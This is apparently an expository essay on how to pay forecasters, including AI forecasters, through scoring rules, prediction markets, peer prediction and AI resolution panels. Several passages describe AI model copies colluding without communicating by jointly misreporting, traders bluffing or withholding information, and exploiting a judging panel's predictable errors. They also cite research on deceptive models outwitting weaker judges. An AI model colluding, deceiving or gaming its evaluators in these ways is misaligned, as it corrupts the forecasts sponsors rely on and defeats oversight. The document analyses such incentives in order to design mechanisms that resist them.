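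Participants noticed the problem when Numerai introduced staking on this score. In the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, one of them accepted that the score helps the fund adjust its weights but called it "totally unfair" to users, who want to be paid for what their models have already contributed. This participant thought the separate payment for correlation with the results covered that contribution but was too low. Another replied that correlation measures only how well a model predicts. Both had a point, since paying for correlation still rewards good models that the Meta Model already uses fully, but it also rewards copies of them.

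## Can forecasters profit by colluding, splitting up or holding back?

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for a forecaster that acts alone, uses one name and reports once. AI forecasters can easily break all three conditions. One company can run many of them, a new account costs almost nothing, and a trading program can return to a market any number of times.

### Agreeing on a report

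Suppose a sponsor pays each forecaster $1 minus its Brier score. One forecaster believes the probability is 0.4, another believes it is 0.8, and they agree to both report 0.6.

| Reports | Total pay if the event happens | Total pay if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | $1.68 | $1.28 |

They gain 8 cents whatever the outcome. This is twice the diversity term of their honest forecasts, so if they split it evenly, each gets the amount the sponsor could have saved by averaging those forecasts.

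The statistician Simon French pointed out this weakness in 1985. Chun and Shachter proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) that every strictly proper scoring rule for yes/no events has the same weakness whenever the forecasters disagree. Under the logarithmic score, the two forecasters could gain 0.18 in total by both reporting their logarithmic pool, 0.62.

A sponsor that pays by Brier score and only wants the plain average may lose only the 8 cents, because the average of the reports is still 0.6. But a sponsor that wants more than the average can't see that the forecasters disagreed, give more weight to the better one or learn which was more accurate. The pair could also shift the average, because any shared report between about 0.55 and 0.63 guarantees them a profit.

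Forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, submits their average under each forecaster's name, pays each forecaster what its own report would have earned, and keeps the difference. The portal makes a sure profit without knowing anything about the event. A company that resells forecasts from several AI models could do the same.

When pay depends on relative accuracy, colluders gain at the expense of the other forecasters. If the pair above are two of four forecasters with $1 stakes in a weighted-score mechanism, they gain 4 cents between them and the other two lose 2 cents each. If all four colluded, they could gain nothing as a group, because the payments always sum to zero. Chun and Shachter calculate that, in a large group of forecasters, colluders gain most when they hold half of the total stake.

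A logarithmic market maker is harder to exploit this way. If colluders trade one after another, their combined payment depends only on the price before the first trade and the price after the last, so a compromise can't guarantee them more. Chun and Shachter found a sure profit only by assuming that outsiders trade before each colluder and ignore what the colluders have done, and they admit this is a strong assumption.

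### Rules that resist collusion

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, designed a strictly proper rule that prevents sure profits from collusion as long as no report is too close to 0 or 1. Let S be the sum of all n forecasts minus n/2, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each forecaster receives:

S^k + k × (x − own forecast) × S^(k−1)

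Here k is a large even number. A group's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports. Raising that sum costs the group money if the event doesn't happen, and lowering it costs the group money if the event does, so no change to the sum earns the group more in both cases.

However, the rule is far too expensive to use. With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must exceed 35, and a single payment can exceed a trillion dollars. The sponsor could shrink all the payments in proportion, but then most forecasters would have almost nothing at stake. For example, if the largest possible gap between a forecaster's payments for "yes" and "no" were $1 million, the gap would be less than a trillionth of a cent when the five forecasts average 0.6.

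Freeman and colleagues also suggest paying every forecaster the score of the median report. Colluders can then change their pay only by moving the median, which costs them money under one of the outcomes. Honesty is never worse than lying, but a forecaster that submits 50% without doing any research earns as much as the best one. To separate good forecasters from bad ones, the sponsor can pay each forecaster mainly for being on the right side of 50% and add a small payment for the median's score. This scheme still gives a forecaster little reward for saying 90% instead of 60%.

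A year later, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a strictly proper rule under which forecasters can't make a sure profit by colluding, whatever they report. It scores each forecast as 1 minus twice its Brier score. With m forecasters, each receives its own score minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, plus an adjustment that depends only on that average and the outcome.

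But colluders can raise their expected payment. In the paper's example, every forecaster believes the probability is 50% and they all report 100%. With ten forecasters, this raises each one's expected payment by 40, although its own score ranges only from −1 to 1. The payment rises because each forecaster is paid more when the others' average is inaccurate.

I think this makes the rule a bad choice for copies of one model. Although it was meant to stop collusion, ten copies with the same belief can gain a great deal under it by lying together. They couldn't gain this way if a sponsor paid each one separately by Brier score.

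### Entering twice

A forecaster can also pretend to be several. Suppose forecasters A and B have overlapping evidence. Either forecast alone is worth $6 to the sponsor, and both together are worth $8. Under the Shapley value, each forecaster receives $4. If A opens a second account and submits the same forecast, B joins first in a third of the possible orders, adding $6, and adds $2 in the rest. B's payment falls to $3.33, and A's two accounts collect $4.67 for the same evidence. With ten accounts, A would collect $5.64.

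The table shows how A's second account changes the payments under several rules. The Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value, averages a forecaster's contribution over every possible group of the others, but it gives each group equal weight.

| Rule | One account each: A, B | A's two accounts | B after A's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate payment | $6, $6 | $12 | $6 |
| Shapley value | $4, $4 | $4.67 | $3.33 |
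| Logarithmic market, random trading order | $4, $4 | $4.67 | $3.33 |
| Banzhaf value | $4, $4 | $4 | $3 |
| Leave-one-out payment | $2, $2 | $0 | $2 |

Copying is profitable under the Shapley value here because A's and B's evidence overlaps. Suppose instead that their evidence were worth $10 together and nothing separately, like the facts held by the Iowan and the political analyst. A second account would then cut A's total from $5 to $3.33, because B would more often join after one of A's accounts and get the credit for completing the pair.

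Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in markets for data, where sellers supply data to improve a buyer's predictions. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, proposed reducing each seller's Shapley value according to how similar its data is to everyone else's. At the setting they recommend, each identical rival halves a seller's payment. If two sellers have the same data, worth $6, each receives $1.50 instead of $3. If one of them adds a copy, its total payment falls to $1.

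*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) points out two drawbacks of the remedy. Half the money goes unpaid even when nobody cheats, and a spiteful seller can still use copies to hurt a rival. In this example, the copy costs its owner 50 cents and the honest rival $1. The Banzhaf value, which *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends as a defence against copying, also leaves B worse off in the table.

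Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the sponsor doesn't know who owns each account, no rule can both pay out all the money and remove the gain from copying. If the rule pays out everything, three identical accounts must receive a third each, so someone who owns two of them gets two thirds. If that person had only one account, there would be two accounts in total and each would receive half.

Falconer and colleagues change how the market measures a seller's contribution. The usual method gives a seller credit for what its data reveals about other sellers' data. Their method holds the seller's data fixed and varies the other data as though the two were unrelated, so the seller gets credit only for how the prediction model uses its own data. They prove that this removes the incentive to copy, but the method requires a sponsor that can fit a model to everyone's inputs.

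Penalising similar forecasts would be riskier than penalising similar data, because two forecasters may both correctly forecast 70% from separate evidence. To check whether their evidence was separate, a sponsor would need to compare their sources, or their errors over many questions.

### Splitting a trade or a stake

In a logarithmic market that charges no fees, splitting a trade gains nothing because the payments for the smaller trades add up to the payment for the whole trade. With b = 100, a trader that moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 earns $33.65 if the event happens. If it uses one account to move the price to 0.60 and another to move it to 0.70, the accounts earn $18.23 and $15.42, the same total. A flat fee per trade would make splitting more expensive.

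Extra accounts can still help their owner get around limits on how much each account can bet, collect any free starting money, and improve the chance of trading early. This last advantage is why the market with a random trading order does no better than the Shapley value in the table.

The weighted-score mechanism also protects against splitting, but WALLA doesn't. Its charge grows with the square of the stake, so splitting a stake between two accounts lowers the total charge. Suppose the others have staked a total of 1, and a forecaster expects to beat their average score by 0.20. With c at 0.5, it would stake 0.20 through one account and expect to earn 0.020. If it instead staked 0.15 through each of two accounts under WALLA I, it would expect to earn about 0.030 in total, even though each account's score raises the other's baseline. Its weight in the pool would also rise from 17% to 23%.

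Vitali and Pinson state that the guarantees of their wind-power market assume distinct sellers who don't collude. Each of the nine models earned close to £11 of the daily £100, so a seller who entered the same model twice could expect nearly £20.

### When traders wait or bluff

A trader that can return to a logarithmic market may profit by hiding what it knows. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Yiling Chen, Stanko Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) found that this incentive depends on how the traders' information is related.

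If the traders have separate clues about the same outcome, they should trade at once, because the clues are substitutes: each is worth less once the market reflects the other. This is why the second trader expected a smaller profit than the first in the earlier example with independent clues. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proved that honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium when the clues are independent given the outcome.

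Facts can also be complements, which are worth more together than apart. The earlier contract on a candidate winning both Iowa and the presidency opens at $0.25. Whoever trades first expects to make $21.58, and whoever trades second can settle the question and expects to make $34.66. If the Iowan has the first and third turns, he would rather skip the first, let the analyst reveal her fact and then trade.

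He might also bluff. Suppose he knows that the candidate lost Iowa, so the contract is worthless. If he trades honestly and lowers the price to zero, he earns $28.77. If he instead raises the price to $0.50, as if the candidate had won, he loses $40.55 on that trade. But there is a 50% chance that the analyst knows the results match, in which case she will raise the price further. If she raises it to $0.99, he can then make about $460 by selling. Bluffing earns more on average than trading honestly if she would raise the price above $0.75.

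A sensible analyst would anticipate this and trust the price less. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proved that revealing information honestly and immediately isn't an equilibrium when the traders' facts are independent of each other but jointly determine the answer. With unlimited turns, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information in a finite time. This is compatible with Ostrovsky's theorem that the price of a separable contract is eventually right, but a sponsor with a deadline may not be able to wait.

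Their remedy is to pay less for later trades. The Iowan in the example would stop waiting if the third turn paid less than 62% as much as the first for the same price change. Lowering b over time has this effect, but it also reduces the reward for genuine news that arrives late.

### Copies that coordinate without talking

Copies of one model may be able to collude without communicating. If they receive the same instructions and reason in the same way, each can predict what the others will do. In the example with ten copies that believe 50%, if all of them were reporting 100%, a copy that switched to 50% alone would gain 0.5, but if all ten switched, each would lose 40. A copy that expects the others to choose as it does might therefore lie, even though honesty is its best reply to any fixed set of reports.

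Common ownership can also remove the reason to hold back. If one operator owns both the Iowan and the analyst, they earn about $56 together whichever trades first, so the operator gains nothing by delaying unless outsiders are also trading. But two copies that each maximise their own profit might both wait.

The best evidence of silent collusion comes from simpler programs. In simulations by Dou and others (2025), cited by Galanis, trading programs that learned from rewards came to collude, making the market less competitive and its prices less efficient. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji identified two causes. Some programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish rivals when prices suggested that someone had traded aggressively. Others shared a learning bias that led them all to abandon aggressive trading after bad luck. Copies of one model seem especially likely to share such a bias.

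It is unclear how far this applies to language models in a logarithmic market. In the simulated stock market, informed traders could protect their profits by trading less and keeping the price from moving against them. In a logarithmic market, however, a group with the same evidence loses expected profit if its final trade doesn't move the price all the way to the probability it believes. Galanis's language models withheld information in their messages, but most of them lost money, so there is no sign that they colluded successfully.

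### Pushing the price on purpose

A manipulator may accept a loss in the market because it gains elsewhere from a false price. Suppose b is 100, the price is 0.50, and the evidence supports 0.50. Moving the price to 0.70 costs the manipulator $8.72 on average. A company might pay this if a higher price would help it raise money.

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea (2009) argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that a manipulator's losses can attract better-informed traders. Suppose a run costs $10 and produces a clue that is right 70% of the time. If the price is 0.50 without manipulation, the clue is worth $8.23, less than the run costs, so nobody buys it. If a manipulator moves the price to 0.70, the clue is worth $16.95, so it is worth buying. Depending on the clue, the trader that buys it will leave the price at 0.70 or move it to 0.30, and either is a better forecast than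 0.50.

This works only if other traders suspect manipulation but can't tell which way the manipulator is pushing the price. If they knew the price was too high, someone could return it to 0.50 and collect the $8.72 without doing any research. If they mistook the manipulation for real evidence, they might leave the price alone or push it further.

In earlier experiments, attempts to manipulate prices did little lasting harm. In a 2006 laboratory study by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, some traders were offered a bonus for raising the price, but the others allowed for this and the price was as accurate as it was without the bonuses. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random trades in a US election market in 2000 and found that prices soon recovered.

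The larger field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi is less reassuring, because price changes were still detectable after 60 days. The effects faded over time, though, and markets with more traders or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. A market with hundreds of AI traders could still lack that protection if they all ran the same model and misread the price in the same way. An operator could look for such errors by getting forecasts from copies of the model that haven't seen the price.

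## What can be paid for when no outcome will be observed?

A sponsor who uses a scoring rule or an ordinary market can't pay anyone until somebody observes the outcome. An operator who forecasts infection rates for 2040 would have to wait 14 years for the money. If a city never doubles its police force, nobody will learn how much doing so would have reduced crime. Other questions, such as whether a post counts as misinformation, have no agreed answer. In these cases a sponsor can compare a forecaster's answers with those of other forecasters, compare the forecaster's own answers with one another, or appoint a judge.

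### Predicting another forecaster's report

When no outcome will be observed, the simplest approach is to pay forecasters for agreeing with each other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why this fails, using product reviews. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A buyer who had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that another buyer had a good one. If she is paid for agreeing with that buyer, she will report a good experience.

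Their peer-prediction method asks each buyer only about her own experience. The sponsor uses Bayes' rule to turn her report into a forecast of another buyer's report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The forecast probability that the other buyer will report "good" is 71% if she reports "good" and 54% if she reports "bad". The table gives the expected logarithmic scores.

| Actual experience | Honest report | False report |
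|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.69 | −0.76 |

(Miller and colleagues give −0.75 for the last figure because they round intermediate results.) A buyer expects to earn more by telling the truth because only then does the sponsor's forecast match her own belief. This requires the other buyer to be honest too, and everyone, including the sponsor, to know the 85% and 45% figures. The buyers' experiences must also be independent once we know whether the product is good.

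The method can also pay for effort. A buyer who reports "good" without trying the product expects a score of −0.656, while one who tries it and reports honestly averages −0.632. If trying the product costs $1, the sponsor must multiply the scores by about 42 to cover that cost. The same calculation applies to an AI forecaster deciding whether to run a search.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always reporting "good". If every buyer does this, each scores −0.34, which is better than the honest average, and none gains by switching to "bad".

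### Answers that are more popular than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the sponsor to know any probabilities in advance. The sponsor asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then pays for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second payment is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

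*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, most people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if it weren't the capital and 90% would if it were, and that everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking both cases equally likely. "Yes" voters then predict that 78% will vote "yes", and "no" voters predict 66%. Only 60% actually do, so "no" is more popular than either group predicted, and the method correctly chooses it.

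| | Philadelphia isn't the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual "yes" votes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 73% | 77% |
| Payment for answering "yes" | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| Payment for answering "no" | 0.42 | −0.83 |

The majority says "yes" in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is right in both. Someone who leans towards "yes" expects 0.02 from saying "yes" and −0.33 from saying "no". Someone who leans towards "no" expects 0.17 from saying "no" and −0.12 from saying "yes". Honesty is an equilibrium because people treat their own opinion as evidence of how common that opinion is, so each expects the rest of the crowd to underestimate how many people share it. The argument requires a large crowd whose members start with the same beliefs and whose private evidence is independent once the right answer is fixed.

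Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular answer made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The method also helped with pricing art. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals recognised it only 10% of the time. This was because they all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted the same knowledge many times.

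The "surprisingly popular" method can correct for a misleading clue that everyone shares if enough people know better and expect to be outvoted, but not if nobody knows better. If a hundred copies of a model all say "yes" after predicting that 95% would, the method picks "yes" even if the right answer is "no".

### Two models with the same misleading cue

Training on the same text can break the independence assumption behind these methods. Suppose a sponsor asks two models whether a policy worked, and nobody will ever find out. In training, both saw the same popular claim that the policy worked. The claim is worthless as evidence, and each model knows the other saw it. Each has also found a document of its own that has a 60% chance of being right, and the answer in the first model's document is "no".

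The sponsor uses peer prediction and doesn't know about the claim. It assumes that each answer is independently right 60% of the time, so it treats an answer as a 52% forecast that the other model will agree. It pays $100 times the improvement in logarithmic score over a forecast of 50%. The table shows the first model's expected earnings.

| First model's answer | Other model reports its document | Other model repeats the claim |
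|---|---|---|
| "No", as its document says | $0.08 | −$4.08 |
| "Yes", as the claim says | −$0.24 | $3.92 |

Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, but a very fragile one. The first model earns more by repeating the claim if it assigns more than a 4% probability to the other repeating it. If both repeat it, each earns $3.92 instead of 8 cents. Peer prediction rewards agreement beyond what the sponsor expects, and models can agree for reasons other than the truth.

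In practice, the same wrong answers attract different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes much of the agreement among models that answered incorrectly to these attractive wrong options.

One remedy is to compare the model with a reference that hasn't absorbed the claim, such as a model with different training or a human expert. Repeating the claim would then lose the first model 24 cents on average. Better private evidence also helps. If each document were right 90% of the time, and the sponsor knew this, the model would earn more on average by reporting honestly unless the other model had more than a 39% chance of repeating the claim.

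The sponsor can also check some answers against real outcomes. Suppose the other model always repeats the claim, and the sponsor scores each checked answer as a 60% forecast at the same rate. Honesty costs the first model $8.00 on an unchecked question and earns it an extra $8.11 on a checked one, so the sponsor would have to check about half the questions for honesty to pay more. If it can check only 5%, the payments on those must be about 19 times as large. If the questions will never resolve, the sponsor could mix in similar ones that will, but this works only if the models can't tell them apart.

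### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to written answers. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, then estimates it again after reading a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If every model always gives the same answer, a well-informed expert can already predict it, so reading the second answer doesn't raise the probability and the reward is zero.

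The researchers used these rewards to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model after malicious fine-tuning had made it less truthful. The training recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of a judge, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert.

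These results are good evidence that the method can discourage deliberate deception, but it can still reward mistakes that models share. Qiu and colleagues prove that models do best by honestly reporting their "personal answers", so a model that learned a misconception in training does best by reporting it. A second proof allows models to start from different beliefs, provided that there are many models and their beliefs are independent draws from the same population. If most of that population has learned the same falsehood, most of a large sample will have learned it too.

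### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also use its own final forecast in place of the outcome. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters take turns changing a probability, as they would with a logarithmic market maker. After each turn, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the final forecast is r, a forecaster that moved the probability from p to p′ receives:

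b × (r × ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)))

With b = 100, a forecaster that moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 earns $20.94 if the final forecast is 0.85. If later forecasters are honest, the expected final forecast, given the information available when it reports, is its own 0.70. Its expected payment is therefore $8.23, the same as in an ordinary logarithmic market.

But a forecaster might mislead those who come after it. Suppose the market opens at 0.50 and a forecaster's evidence supports 0.60, but it reports 0.90 and the others believe it. If only one forecaster follows, with an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, the first can expect to earn $32.57 by lying and $2.01 by being honest. If eight follow, each with an independent clue, their evidence corrects most of the distortion, and the first can expect to earn only about $1.50 by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues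 therefore pay the last few forecasters a flat fee and everyone else by the formula. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough forecasters follow each one who is paid by the formula.

This protection depends on the later forecasters having independent evidence. If the eight are copies with the same clue, and they know it, they will move the forecast no further than one of them would, so lying earns $32.57 again. A sponsor would therefore need to count separate sources of evidence instead of forecasters when deciding how many should receive the flat fee.

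Srinivasan and colleagues suggest two other designs that might suit AI forecasters. The sponsor could place several forecasters it trusts at the end of the market, perhaps with documents of their own. It could also run two markets, hide each market's forecasts from participants in the other, and use each market to settle the other, though each price would then reflect only half the information. Neither design helps if all the forecasters learned the same falsehood in training.

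*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, calling a self-resolving market a bubble without a fundamental value. The proof answers part of this objection, because under its assumptions the final forecast reflects the evidence. But it doesn't show that real forecasters would behave this way, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments. A market on whether scientific studies would replicate predicted 75% of the results correctly, and its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The traders had expected it to be settled on real outcomes, though, so the review rightly rejects it as evidence for self-resolving markets.

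### Checking a forecaster against itself

A sponsor can check a single forecaster's answers for contradictions without comparing them with other forecasters' answers. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures such contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a logarithmic market maker with b = 100 quoted those two chances as prices, the trader could guarantee a profit of about $1.

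The researchers tested ten kinds of check on several language models, with and without written reasoning. One check uses conditional forecasts. A forecaster that gives event A a 50% chance, and event B a 40% chance if A happens, should give a 20% chance that both happen. The questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare the models' contradictions with the accuracy of their forecasts. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to have worse Brier scores.

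| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy much better than the exam did, but the combined checks were only slightly better. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from about a dozen forecasters, several of which used the same model. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

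Consistency seems more useful for finding bad forecasters than for deciding payments. A forecaster that always says 50% passes several of the checks, and one that wrongly gives an event 90% is still consistent if it gives the opposite 10%. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks they targeted, but didn't reliably make it more consistent on the others or more accurate.

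A published set of 3,000 consistency checks is based on questions that resolve no later than 2028. A sponsor can use the checks now to spot careless forecasters, then see in 2028 whether the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

### Letting an AI panel decide

Sometimes the event has happened, but someone still has to read the evidence and decide the answer. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether a panel of AI models could do this for 1,189 questions from Kalshi. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta received the same search results, with up to ten sources per question. They either voted independently or read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer.

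| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Independent majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after deliberation | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than the best single model. Kota calls the improvement significant, but the paper's significance tests compare only the voting methods with one another. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but the errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

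Kota's experiment provides almost no evidence that deliberation itself caused the poor result that followed it. Kota attributes the result to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two answers is far too small to explain a gap of seven percentage points. The models in the deliberation test must therefore have been about six points less accurate before they read one another's reasoning, possibly because of different prompts or failed runs.

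Some of the shared errors came from missing evidence. None of the ten sources for one question mentioned that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models wrongly answered "no". In other cases the models misread the evidence in the same way. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Since the models agreed on both questions, no way of counting their votes could have produced the right answers.

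Disagreement among the models was still a useful warning, since the majority was then right only 58% of the time. When the models agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right on 97.87% of questions. A market could let the panel settle questions that meet both conditions, 47% of the total, and send the rest to people. Kota chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions, so the accuracy might be somewhat lower on new ones.

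A market settled by a panel pays traders for predicting the panel, as peer prediction would. If the panel is wrong 17% of the time in either direction, a trader who gives an event a 90% chance should expect the panel to rule "yes" only 76% of the time. If people settle the doubtful questions correctly and the panel is wrong on 2% of the rest, that figure becomes 88% for the questions left to the panel. A trader that runs the panel's three models could also predict many of its mistakes, and would earn more by betting on them than by betting on the truth.
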